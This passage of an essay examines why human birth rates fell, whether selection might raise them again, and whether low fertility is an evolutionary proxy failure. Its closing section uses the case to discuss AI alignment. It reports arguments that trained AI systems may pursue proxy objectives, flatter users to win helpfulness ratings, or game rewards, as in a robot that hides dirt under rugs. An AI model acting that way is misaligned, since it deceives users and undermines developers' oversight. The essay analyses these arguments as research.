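The women's social contacts suggest how this might have happened. In more educated communities, women's close contacts were better educated, even when the women themselves had little education. Almost half of all contacts lived outside the woman's own community, so small-family norms could have spread from one village to another. Women in more educated communities did not have a larger share of non-relatives or people of their own generation among their close contacts, which counts against Newson's hypothesis and against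 models in which education works by increasing contact with peers.

Copying would produce these findings, but the study observed people at only one time and could not assign them to villages. Places where families were already small may have kept girls at school for longer. Economic competition could also explain the findings. A mother who left school early may still want her children to compete for jobs with the children of graduates next door, and may have fewer children so that she can pay for their education.

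Other people's influence seems to depend on how far births have already fallen. Colleran and Mace (2015), in *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use*, studied the same Polish communities and separated using any contraception from using "artificial" methods, which were more taboo. Colleran reports that research at the later stage of the transition these communities had reached has found strong effects consistent with copying, while studies of places where births have only begun to fall have often found little evidence of it.

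She suggests that the causes may differ by stage, with costs perhaps mattering more at the start and copying mattering more later. But copying is harder to detect at the start. If only three women in a village use contraception, researchers can't learn much from whether they know one another. Contraceptive use is also an imperfect guide to small-family norms, because in sub-Saharan Africa women who use it often have more children than women who don't.

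### Is schooling a cost or an idea?

The conclusions of the Bangladesh and Poland studies both depend on how schooling is interpreted. Shenk and colleagues treated a woman's education mainly as an economic influence, because it raises her earnings and the reward for investing in her children. Colleran and colleagues treated average education as a sign of which ideas people encounter. Schooling can affect both income and ideas. Nurul Alam, one of Shenk's co-authors, told Haq that educated women may also learn norms that favour fewer children.

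Statistical adjustment can't easily separate the economic and cultural effects of schooling on births. If each year of school reduces a woman's births by 0.2, the data will look the same whether the reduction comes from higher wages, from meeting teachers with small families, or from both. Adjusting for wages removes part of the economic effect, but it also removes some of the cultural effect, because a woman who has learned to want a career may earn more for that reason.

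One response is to combine the explanations. In 2014, Kristin Snopkowski and Hillard Kaplan put embodied capital, cultural norms and women's employment into a single model. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of Chilean women, treats Shenk's three kinds of explanation as complementary and predicts that their importance will vary from place to place. Combining the explanations is more realistic, but it is still hard to decide which part of education's effect belongs to which explanation.

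Events that change only one influence on family size are more informative. The health campaign in the American South made schooling more worthwhile, and the trial of Bradlaugh and Besant changed what people heard about birth control. Births fell after both, so neither economic incentives nor ideas can be ruled out. Researchers could also check whether less educated Polish women with educated neighbours spend more on each child. They should if competition is the reason they have fewer children, but they might not if they are only copying their neighbours' family size.

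Copying may also determine what parents think each child needs, a belief Kaplan and Lancaster left largely unexplained. Newson and colleagues give the example of a couple who can afford only three bedrooms and stop at two children because they believe each child needs its own room. The couple are responding to the price of a larger house, as Becker would predict, but they learned from other people that each child should have a room.

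## Will natural selection raise birth rates again?

Some couples have four children where most have one or two. If the children inherit whatever made their parents want a large family, people like them will become more common in each generation, and birth rates should eventually rise. Low fertility would then last only until selection catches up with a sudden change in conditions. Biologists can estimate how fast this should happen, but the estimate assumes that conditions stop changing.

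### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders use a simple formula to predict how much a trait will change in one generation:

R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is how much the chosen parents differ from the population average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genetic differences parents can pass on. R is the predicted change. If a farmer breeds only from sheep that weigh 10 kilos more than average, and the heritability of weight is 0.3, the lambs should grow up 3 kilos heavier than the old average.

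Nobody selects human parents this way, but people with more children contribute more to the next generation. Suppose one woman has one child and another has three. The average woman has two children, but three of the four children come from the larger family, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children. The selection differential is the difference between these averages, 0.5. In general, it equals the variance in the number of children (the average squared distance from the mean) divided by the mean.

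If women average 1.8 children with a variance of 1.5, the differential is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. With a heritability of 0.2, the predicted rise is 0.2 × 0.83, or about 0.17 children, so the next generation would average 1.97. If the variance and heritability stayed the same, the generation after that, about 60 years after the first, would average 2.12, just above replacement.

This prediction assumes that the genes that gave parents large families will do the same for their children, so it can fail if conditions change. For example, genes that make people careless might lead to more births among couples who rely on a daily pill, but not among couples who use an implant that works for years. Parents may also pass on a tendency to have large families through religion rather than genes, which the equation does not cover.

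### How heritable is family size?

*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews estimates of this heritability. In 1930, the biologist Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. Since a mother passes on half her genes, a heritability of about 0.4 would produce the link with mothers. The link with grandmothers was about half as strong, as expected if fertility is inherited genetically, though a religion or a farm passed down through the family could produce a similar pattern.

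Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. Among Danish women, the heritability of fertility was close to zero before the demographic transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. Collins and Page suggest that genetic differences that had mattered little before became important under new conditions, such as better contraception. Most modern estimates lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

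Twin studies may not fully separate the effects of genes from those of other things relatives share. Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* by testing whether unrelated women who were genetically more similar also had more similar numbers of children. Among 6,758 British and Dutch women, common genetic variants explained about 10 per cent of the variation in number of children, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The method misses rare variants, so the full heritability may be higher.

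The difference greatly affects forecasts. The British women in the sample averaged 2.07 children with a variance of 1.46, so a heritability of 0.1 predicts a rise of only 0.07 children per generation. Collins and Page use a heritability of 0.3 and assume that family sizes vary as they would by chance, which makes the variance equal to the mean and the differential exactly 1. That predicts a rise of 0.3. A country with 1.4 births per woman would return to 2.1 in two or three generations at the faster rate and ten at the slower one. Their assumption about family sizes also overstates the variance among Americans, who are far more likely to have exactly two children than chance would predict.

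Geneticists have identified few of the genes that influence how many children people have. In *The relationships between women's reproductive factors*, the nine genetic variants most clearly linked to the number of live births explained only 0.17 per cent of the variation among about 250,000 British women. Birth rates could still recover, because selection can act on thousands of tiny genetic effects at once.

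The link between parents' and children's family sizes can also change within a few decades. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, the link between parents' and daughters' family sizes was half as strong for daughters born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of other rich countries had found that the link was stable or growing.

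### What selection favours now

Women who have their first child early tend to have more children, and Tropf and colleagues found that this link is partly genetic. The genetic correlation between age at first birth and number of children was −0.62, so selection should be making women genetically more inclined to start early. But the average age at first birth has risen by four or five years since the 1970s in nearly all European countries and the United States. They call this an "evolutionary override", because changes in education, work and contraception had a much larger effect than selection.

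The same thing happened in Estonia. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, used population registers to study people born between 1925 and 1977. Selection for early first births was strongest among women with only primary education. In that group, women who had their first child one standard deviation later had fewer children, by 30 per cent of the average for all women born in the same year. Among women with higher education, the difference was 14 per cent. Yet women with higher education who were born in 1977 had their first child at an average age of 27.4, three years later than those born in 1966.

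Estonia also shows that conditions can raise births quickly. People born in 1927 had 1.5 to 1.7 children on average, and those born in the late 1950s had 1.9 to 2.0. Meitern and Hõrak link the rise partly to Soviet housing, because young married couples with children had a better chance of getting a flat. In one generation, births rose by about twice as much as the breeder's equation predicted in the example above. They fell again among people born in the 1960s.

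Selection also acts on genes linked to education. Researchers measure these with polygenic scores, which add up the small estimated effects of many variants. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (2024) finds that selection has worked against scores associated with more education. Inverse reports that a researcher named Beauchamp estimated the effect at about 1.5 months less education per generation. Average schooling in England rose by nearly seven years over the nineteenth century, or roughly two years per generation, so social change can raise education about 15 times as fast as selection lowers it.

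Even this small effect may differ between the sexes. Estonian women with primary education had 0.4 more children on average than women with higher education, but among men born since the 1950s, those with higher education came to have the most children. Men and women pass on mostly the same genes, so selection on one sex could partly cancel selection on the other. But some fathers are missing from Estonian registers, and if most of them are poorly educated, the pattern among men is weaker than it looks.

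None of this is direct evidence that people are evolving to want more children. Selection may instead be favouring impatience. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* tests a genetic score for preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The score explained 1.9 per cent of the variation in women's age at first birth, and people with higher scores had their first child earlier. But its link with number of children was not statistically significant in either sex.

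### Forecasts of a recovery

Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline is not permanent?*, criticise demographers for treating the fall in births as irreversible because it has happened so often. They give several reasons why births could rise again. Selection may favour genetic variants that raise fertility. A large, diverse and unequal population may struggle to maintain a single norm of small families. And modern life requires more and more resources, so the conditions that keep births low may not last.

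Collins and Page quantified the genetic argument by modifying the United Nations' projections. The UN had assumed that fertility in countries that have completed the transition would fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead let it rise according to the breeder's equation.

| Median projection for the end of the century | UN method | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World births per woman | 1.82 | 2.21 |
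| European births per woman | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American births per woman | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

World fertility has already fallen to about 2.2 births per woman, the level that Collins and Page projected for 2095–2100. An earlier forecast by Collins and Richards has done worse. In *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (2012), they proposed that a then-recent rise in fertility in rich countries was the start of a broad recovery to above replacement level. Most rebounds in low-fertility countries have since faded, and births in the Nordic countries have fallen rapidly.

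These misses do not show that selection has stopped. Fourteen years is about half a generation, and even Collins and Page's equation predicts a rise of only about 0.15 children in that time. Other changes could easily hide a rise that small. For the same reason, a short rise in births, such as South Korea's since 2024, is not evidence that selection is restoring fertility.

Some biologists expect weaker natural selection to make having children harder. Aitken argues that where couples want only one or two children, those who conceive easily have no more children than those who conceive slowly. Selection then stops favouring genes for high fecundity, the physical capacity to conceive, and fertility treatment helps people with low fecundity pass on their genes. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, say this has already begun. Aitken is more cautious,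 and accepts that longer waits to conceive and declining semen quality are not definitive evidence.

Selection on fecundity has not stopped completely. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes a search of the genomes of 785,604 Europeans that found 43 regions linked to number of children or childlessness. These regions were also associated with puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis and menopause, so reproductive biology still seems to affect how many children people have. People could also come to want more children but find it harder to conceive them, in which case both forecasts would be correct.

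### New reasons to have small families

The most serious objection to Collins and Page's forecast is that societies keep producing new reasons to have few children. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) modelled this. As *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* explains, people in the model inherit a preference for a way of life with many or few children, but can adopt a low-fertility way of life only after seeing someone else live it. At the start, 80 per cent would prefer low fertility but have never seen anyone live that way.

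When only one low-fertility way of life appears, it spreads quickly and births fall. People who prefer large families then have more children and pass on their preference, so births recover. But when new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing, births can stay low.

For example, suppose a new way of life attracts 80 per cent of people, who have 1.4 children each, while the rest have 2.8. The average is 1.68. If children have families the same size as their parents did, those with large families make up a third of the next generation and half of the one after, and the average rises to 1.87 and then to 2.1. But suppose another way of life appears just before the average reaches 2.1, and attracts 80 per cent of everyone, including most people whose parents resisted the last one. The average falls back to 1.68. If this happens every two generations, the average never reaches 2.1.

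Collins and Page accept that their projections assume no new way of life of this kind, but they argue that people may become better adapted to modern life in general. Women already work nearly as much as men, couples have almost complete control over births, and very few children die. To lower birth rates again, a new influence would therefore have to differ from those that today's larger families have already resisted.

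Much depends on what their descendants inherit. People who want children for their own sake would probably go on having them whatever new temptations appeared. People whose parents had large families because the parents disliked school might have fewer children if an absorbing form of virtual reality appeared, one of the future influences mentioned by Collins and Page. They cite an American study in which the heritability of people's desires, ideals and expectations about family size ranged from 0.24 to 0.76. Selection could therefore act on some differences in desire, but nobody has shown that it is acting mainly on them.

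### Groups that keep having large families

Births could also recover through culture alone, if religious groups with large families keep enough of their children. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that this is harder than it sounds. Let F be the number of daughters each woman in a high-fertility group has, and p the share of daughters who go on to have large families themselves. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

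p × F < 1.

In their example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 per cent of those daughters stay in the group. So 100 of these women have 120 daughters, of whom only 96 stay. Other women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters join the high-fertility group. Even with these additions, the whole population eventually shrinks by about 1 per cent each generation. A researcher would still find that women from large families tended to have large families.

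Religious Americans partly fit this example. Arenberg and colleagues report that they have more children than other Americans, but that family size fell by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019. A group with more children than its neighbours would normally grow as a share of the population, so many people must have left. The decline does not directly measure how many children leave, because it also reflects converts, immigration and deaths.

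Closed groups such as the Old Order Anabaptists could do much better. A group whose women each have about six children, three of them daughters, can lose up to two thirds of its daughters without shrinking. Suppose one woman in a population of 1,000 women belongs to such a group and a third of its daughters leave in each generation, while all other women average 0.8 daughters. The population falls to about 380 by the sixth generation, but then grows again and passes 1,000 in the ninth.

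That takes about 250 years, and women in the group must keep having six children each on average for the whole period. Recent experience makes this doubtful. Arenberg and colleagues examined surveys from 48 mostly poorer countries and found that the number of children women had by age 30 was falling in all but two. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence, and births fell in every group. But none of these groups is as closed as the Amish, so it remains uncertain what will happen in the most isolated communities.

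### What a recovery would mean for evolved preferences

If genetic selection raised birth rates again, this would support the claim that people's preferences had diverged from fitness, because selection can raise births only if people with today's typical preferences leave fewer descendants than people who want more children. The recovery would show that the divergence was temporary, although it would have lasted several generations. Reaching 2.1 births per woman would not end the divergence, because in Uppsala people with far more than two children had the highest fitness.

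A recovery led by religious groups would be much weaker evidence of a change in evolved preferences. Their members might have the same inherited preferences as everyone else, and have large families because their community expects it and helps them raise the children. Researchers could check this by following people who leave. If those who grew up in a family of eight go on to have two children like their new neighbours, the group's norms kept births high, and its growth has done little to bring inherited preferences back into line with fitness.

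If births stay low because new ways of life keep appearing, the divergence between preferences and fitness could last indefinitely. Selection would still favour people who had more children than their neighbours, but each change in conditions would undo some of its effect. The population could keep shrinking while selection continued.

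## What kind of failure, if any, does the case show?

People who cite small families as an evolutionary failure usually mean that proxies such as sex or status served fitness in the conditions that shaped them but fail in different conditions, or "off-distribution". We can't establish this from birth rates alone, because couples could have two children for other reasons. To test the claim, we need to know what it means for a desire to suit one set of conditions and not another.

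### The best reward for a given set of environments

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number attached to certain events. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward evolution would favour. They kept reward separate from fitness: the program, or agent, pursues the reward, and the researchers score its life by its fitness. The best reward is the one whose pursuit gives the highest expected fitness over a given set of environments:

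r* = arg max E[F(h)].

Here h is everything that happens to the agent in one life, F(h) is the resulting fitness, and E is the average over lives in environments drawn from the set. "Arg max" means the reward that makes this average largest.

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 different rewards, and every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalized thirst. Only a narrow range of penalties helped, and some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

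The difference can be much larger. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, an agent looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. An agent rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because it kept expecting food where it had found food before and got stuck. An agent that moved at random averaged 60.5. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and doing things the agent hadn't done recently at 0.989. With that reward, the agent averaged 408.7 worms, about 370 times as many as the agent rewarded only for eating.

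The taste for novelty made up for the agent's poor memory and eyesight. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, gave the agent a view of the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, no reward did better than one given only for eating. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's proof that people who fully understood their world would do best if they wanted only descendants.

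The definition doesn't guarantee that the best reward will work outside the set. Suppose that each new worm appears exactly where the agent ate the last one. An agent that wanted only worms would soon settle there and eat at almost every step. The novelty seeker would get a reward of only 0.147 per step for staying and eating, because repeated eating isn't novel, but about 0.49 for alternating between two other actions, so it would keep walking away from the food. Even within the set, the best reward only has the highest average fitness, so it may do badly in a rare environment.

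### What the claim needs

Low fertility is a failure of this kind only if couples have lower fitness than they could have attained, have the same wants that used to serve fitness, and fall short because the link between those wants and fitness has changed.

The Uppsala study is good evidence of a shortfall, since people with more children had higher fitness across the whole range of family sizes. But a shortfall doesn't by itself show that conditions have changed. Sorg and colleagues also tested an agent that couldn't see the worm. Even with the reward that was best for its environment, it ate 0.0745 worms per step, more than a third fewer than the 0.1153 eaten by an agent that could keep track of the corridors it had checked. People probably never had as many descendants as a perfect planner would have had, so the question is whether the gap has grown.

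In Finland, the gap between how many future parents mothers could raise and how many they did raise probably widened between the 1880s and the 1950s. Far fewer children died in the 1950s, yet mothers raised no more children who became parents themselves. This is a milder failure than that of a turtle hatchling that crawls towards a road and dies. The gap is larger in countries where women now average about one child, because the number of surviving children has fallen there too.

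It is harder to show that people still want what their ancestors wanted. Births fell too fast for genetic change to be the cause, but this shows only that people's inherited wants are old. Singh and colleagues distinguish primary rewards, which are built in, from secondary rewards, which an agent learns to value because they predict primary ones. Someone born wanting esteem may learn to want a degree in a society that admires graduates. Similarly, a couple's wish to stop at two children could be new even if every built-in want behind it is ancient.

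Some evidence suggests that the link between wants and fitness differs between societies. Among East African herders, livestock from parents helped sons marry and have children. In Uppsala, children from small families gained more schooling and income, but these advantages did not lead to more descendants.

The change in the link between wealth and descendants must also be what made families small. If Blanc is right that French births fell because the Church lost influence, the link could have weakened at the same time without causing the fall.

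### What each explanation says went wrong

The main explanations for small families meet these conditions to different degrees. Hypothetical changes to the food-and-water simulation make them easier to compare.

| Explanation | Similar change in the simulation | Is it a proxy failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Parents seek wealth or standing, or invest heavily in each child | Thirst no longer prevents eating, but the agent still walks to the water | Yes, if these aims used to bring more descendants |
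| Contraception separates sex from births | A new food ends hunger but adds nothing to fitness | Yes, for births that couples would have had only for the sake of sex |
| People copy small families | The agent copies others that eat little | Only in the rule for copying |
| Children cost more, in money or time | Each meal takes longer to eat | Only if the extra cost does not help produce descendants |
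| Small families leave more descendants later | The agent eats less now but lives longer | No |

Kaplan's theory fits the claim best. He argues that parents still follow an old rule for how much to invest in each child, and that the shortfall in fitness arises because a child now needs far more to get a good job than to have a family. If he and Lancaster are right about the Portuguese nobles, though, the failure is older than the demographic transition.

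Contraception differs because it adds an option. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* makes a similar distinction for animals, between cases where people make an old habitat worse and cases where they add a new one. But births in Albania fell while contraception was illegal, so a new option can't fully explain the decline.

On the cultural explanation, the failure is in an old rule for learning, such as copying respected people, while the wish for a small family is new. This can still be a proxy failure, because prestige used to be a rough sign that someone's habits were worth copying. But on this explanation, people's wants have changed since their ancestors' time, as well as their environment.

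Economists' explanations are the hardest to classify, because a rise in the cost of children can reduce births with or without a proxy failure. Suppose a couple has an income of 80 and spends half of it on children, who cost 10 each. They have four children but could raise eight. If the cost rises to 20 and they still spend half their income, they have two. If the extra 10 buys food and medicine that a child needs to survive, they could now raise only four, so they still have half as many as they could. If it buys music lessons that have no effect on the number of grandchildren, they could still raise eight, and the shortfall has grown from four children to six.

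Judging by the Uppsala data, much of what modern parents pay for seems to be like music lessons, in that it doesn't bring them more descendants. Similarly, a mother's lost wages reduce her fitness only if the money would have brought her more descendants. Becker's theory can therefore be right about why births fell even if the fall was a proxy failure.

Parts of the fall in fertility may have different explanations. A couple might have three fewer births than their grandparents because fewer children die, and one fewer because they want to send each child to university. Only the second reduction would show an evolved preference failing to serve fitness, and only if sending the children to university didn't lead to more descendants.

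### Beetles, roads and spider mites

Biologists have studied similar failures in other animals. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) defines an evolutionary trap as a case where the cues an animal uses to make decisions are no longer associated with the same outcomes. According to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), animals in the most severe traps can prefer the option that is worst for their fitness.

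The best-known example is an Australian jewel beetle. The males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. In 1981, entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males trying to mate with brown beer bottles in Western Australia. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* reports that they then placed four bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes two had attracted beetles, and six males in all mounted bottles, according to WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013). The males stayed until the researchers removed them, and one stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. The bottles were dry, so the males weren't attracted by beer.

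The beetle case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) only suggests that the bottles' colour and the light reflected from bumps on the glass attracted the males. To find out which mattered, someone would have to offer males bottles of the same colour without bumps, and bottles with bumps in a different colour. We also can't tell from six males on bottles how many matings the population lost.

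Aquatic insects provide a better example. In *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context*, Robertson, Campbell and colleagues (2017) explain that asphalt polarises the light it reflects, which makes a road look like a pond to these insects. Artificial lights at night can make the false pond more attractive. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes insects laying their eggs on such surfaces, where the eggs die. Both the cue and the harm are clear in this case, but the same paper notes that researchers have documented traps more often than they have worked out the senses and mental processes behind them. In *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence*, Robertson warns that much of the evidence cited for traps may be weak. To demonstrate a trap, researchers need to show that animals prefer a habitat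 and do worse there than in others they could have chosen.

Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, could check whether the preference itself had changed. They kept spider mites under selection in a laboratory for ten generations. Before and after, they measured which plant the mites chose and how good that choice was for them. The mites preferred cucumber to tomato throughout, but the choice became maladaptive. Researchers cannot make the same kind of measurement of what people wanted 50,000 years ago.

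Low fertility is a less clear example than the insects or the mites. Researchers have measured its effect on fitness, arguably better than Gwynne and Rentz could with the beetles, but they haven't isolated a cue, because parents respond to wages, schools, neighbours and the survival of children, which all changed together. *Evolution of the polycrisis* suggests that terminology may have added to the problem. Researchers usually speak of "traps" in animals and "mismatch" in people, so they may have looked less closely at the cues that keep people in a trap.

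People also know things that beetles don't. The male beetle apparently mistakes the bottle for a female, so better eyesight would help him. A couple who use contraception know that they won't conceive, and most couples who stop at two know that they could have a third. Telling them that children from larger families have just as many children as those from smaller families would probably change few minds, because hardly anyone chooses a family size to maximise grandchildren. This information might matter more to parents who wrongly believe that a third child would ruin the other two children's chances of having a family.

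### Were utility and fitness ever the same kind of quantity?

The claim that people's preferences diverged from fitness assumes that the two were once aligned. In *From fitness to utility*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny compares the models of human behavioural ecologists, who treat people as maximising fitness, with those of economists, who treat people as maximising utility. The mathematics is similar, but Sterelny thinks the first kind of model suits small traditional societies and the second suits large modern ones.

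In small societies, Sterelny argues, children learn their values mostly from their parents and their parents' close associates, so values that lower fitness become rarer. Groups with harmful customs may also lose out to other groups, although he acknowledges that this is controversial. In large societies, children learn from many other people, and groups are fewer, larger and more mixed. Both processes therefore weaken, and utility is "decoupled from fitness."

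People can't easily correct values that lower their fitness. A fisherman with a false belief about where the fish are comes home with an empty net and can look elsewhere. But someone with such values may get exactly what she wants, so from her point of view nothing has gone wrong. Sterelny disagrees here with the philosopher Don Ross, who expects harmful values to disappear from the population in the long run. Like the disagreement about whether birth rates will recover, theirs depends on how far children take their values from their parents.

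Sterelny locates the main failure in the process that used to keep learned values in line with fitness. The Old Order Anabaptists fit this account well, since they still have large families and their children grow up among adults who share the parents' values. The timing fits badly. Sterelny traces the move to large, stratified societies over the past 10,000 years, but birth rates stayed high for nearly all of that time and then fell first in France, which was mostly rural and illiterate. The weakening of this process could explain why small-family values were able to spread, but not why they spread when they did.

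Schulz (2014) raises a more basic objection in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*. Some philosophers and biologists treat utility as something like an animal's internal estimate of fitness. Schulz accepts that the two often rank options in the same order, but denies that they play the same role in their respective theories. Selection works by small improvements and can get stuck at a solution that is better only than its neighbours, whereas economists assume that people pick the best option available.

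Fitness is also always about offspring, so biologists can compare it before and after a change. Prairie dogs might cope with extreme temperatures by becoming hardier or by living in burrows, and biologists can ask which would leave more young. Utility represents only one set of preferences. Suppose a woman at 20 wants four children, but by 35 she wants two and has two. We could score her first preferences as 100 for four children and 40 for two, and her later ones as 1 for two and 0 for four. But we could equally multiply either set of scores by a thousand, so we can't compare 100 with 1 to work out whether she gained or lost by changing her mind. We can still say she will probably have fewer descendants.

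Schulz concludes that selection and choice lead to the same result only if utility and fitness rank the options in the same order and the best option nearby is also the best overall. The match also requires either a single set of preferences or some way to compare utility across different sets, such as a physical measure of pleasure.

This objection does not defeat the claim of a proxy failure, which requires only that preferences and fitness rank the options differently. If a couple prefer two children to three and three to four, but four would leave the most descendants and two the fewest, the two rankings are opposed whatever numbers we assign. Researchers can measure how many descendants are lost as a result, as Goodman and colleagues did, but not how far utility has diverged from fitness.

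Schulz's point matters for Rayo and Robson's description of people who sacrifice offspring for other goods. Their description makes sense if people's preferences stayed the same, because one utility function then covers both the children they gave up and the goods they got instead. If people learned to want fewer children, they may have had fewer descendants without giving up any child they wanted.

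## What does the case tell us about AI systems trained on a reward?

Many researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, cite birth control and small families as a warning. They argue that natural selection shaped humans for fitness, but humans don't pursue it, and use birth control to avoid having children they could raise. Developers shape an AI system in a similar way, by repeatedly changing it so that it scores better on some objective. They conclude that a system trained on one objective may come to pursue another.

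The evidence on fertility bears on the first two steps but can't support the third, which is about machines. Writers' conclusions also vary widely in strength, from "this can happen" to "this will happen, and will kill everyone".

### From taste buds to superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote a book calling for a halt to the race to build superintelligent AI, set out the first two steps in essays in 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* uses the example of taste buds, which led people to sugar and fat when these were scarce. Taste buds haven't changed since, but a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and that sex is pleasurable whether or not it could lead to a child.

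In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed the comparison into a theory of machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training searches for a system that scores well on the developers' objective. It may find one that plans towards an objective of its own, which only has to match theirs during training. Suppose developers train a delivery robot in a town where every customer has a red door. "Go to the customer" and "go to the red door" earn the same reward there. In a town where customers have blue doors, a robot that had learned the second aim would still navigate as skilfully but would go to the wrong houses.

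Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted when the two objectives would diverge. He expects some future system to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training, much as people reached the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and thinks the system's abilities will carry over to new situations while its good behaviour will not. He argues that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, so most training pushes it towards general ability, but nothing pushes its aims towards those of its developers in the same way. Similarly, when people became able to understand the concept of fitness, they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of it, and they invented condoms.

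The history of fertility supports only part of this. People who learn about inclusive fitness rarely plan their families around it, so understanding an objective is clearly not enough to make someone want it. But the fall in births didn't follow a leap in ability. Humans had been far more capable than other animals for thousands of years and still had large families. Births fell first in France, which was mostly poor and illiterate at the time.

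Yudkowsky and Soares returned to evolution in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary, they use it to answer people who expect that selecting for friendly responses will produce friendly AI. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement, they explain why selection produced proxies for fitness. Squirrels had to store nuts to survive winter and mate in spring, but their brains couldn't plan this, so selection gave them an urge to hide nuts instead. It was also easier for selection to make sugar taste good than to build in a concept of nutrition.

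They think AI training takes similar shortcuts. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a neural network little by little to improve its score, so it tends to find whatever improves behaviour soonest. Their example is chatbots that flatter people. The training data can fit both the goal of being helpful and the goal of getting users to say the chatbot was helpful, and they think today's systems are learning the second.

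Samuelson and Swinkels offer a different explanation. In their model, a taste for food makes up for errors of judgement even in people who understand fitness. If they are right, developers may sometimes get better results by rewarding something other than what they care about, as Singh and colleagues did when they rewarded novelty. Such a reward could still mislead a system when conditions changed, even though choosing it was not a mistake.

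Food may be a better example than family size for explaining how proxies fail. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what served their fitness became a big one once they could make Oreos and Doritos. The proxy is simple, and it's clear how technology made it diverge from fitness. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't measure how much junk food reduces the number of descendants people have. Researchers have measured the loss of fitness from small families but still disagree about the cause.

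### Did selection have a target?

A January 2025 review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, lists a well-known objection by Kaj Sotala, who argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the target of selection. When soot darkened trees in English industrial areas, birds ate more of the pale peppered moths, and dark moths became common. When the air cleared, pale moths became common again. Selection favoured different colours at different times, whereas developers who train a system to recognise pictures can apply the same test throughout. On this view, we should compare an AI's objective with the particular traits that selection favoured, such as caring for children, which most people still do.

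But selection favoured each moth colour for the same reason: moths of that colour left more offspring. Similarly, a program learning to play Go may give up a tactic once its opponents can beat that tactic, although its reward for winning never changes. In any case, the argument about AI doesn't require selection to have a target. It requires only that a process that kept whatever led to more descendants produced people who want other things.

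The objection does help identify what failed. People still want sex, food and children, but those wants now lead to fewer descendants than people could have. Suppose developers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera detects no dirt. In a house with rugs, it may sweep the dirt under them. The robot still pursues the goal it learned, but the floors are dirty. If the developers had been able to reward clean floors directly, they would be glad that the goal had lasted. So the fact that people still love their children is reassuring about AI systems only if developers can reward what they actually care about.

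*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further, arguing that most people do want their genes to spread, because passing on genes amounts to passing on traits and most people want a future with many people like themselves. One reader replied that people have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, and that whether to call this "aligned" is a matter of interpretation. The Uppsala results support the reader's description, since most people in the cohort had children but would have had higher fitness with more.

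### Does population growth make humans a success?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that human evolution is an example of alignment succeeding. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species, and we don't.

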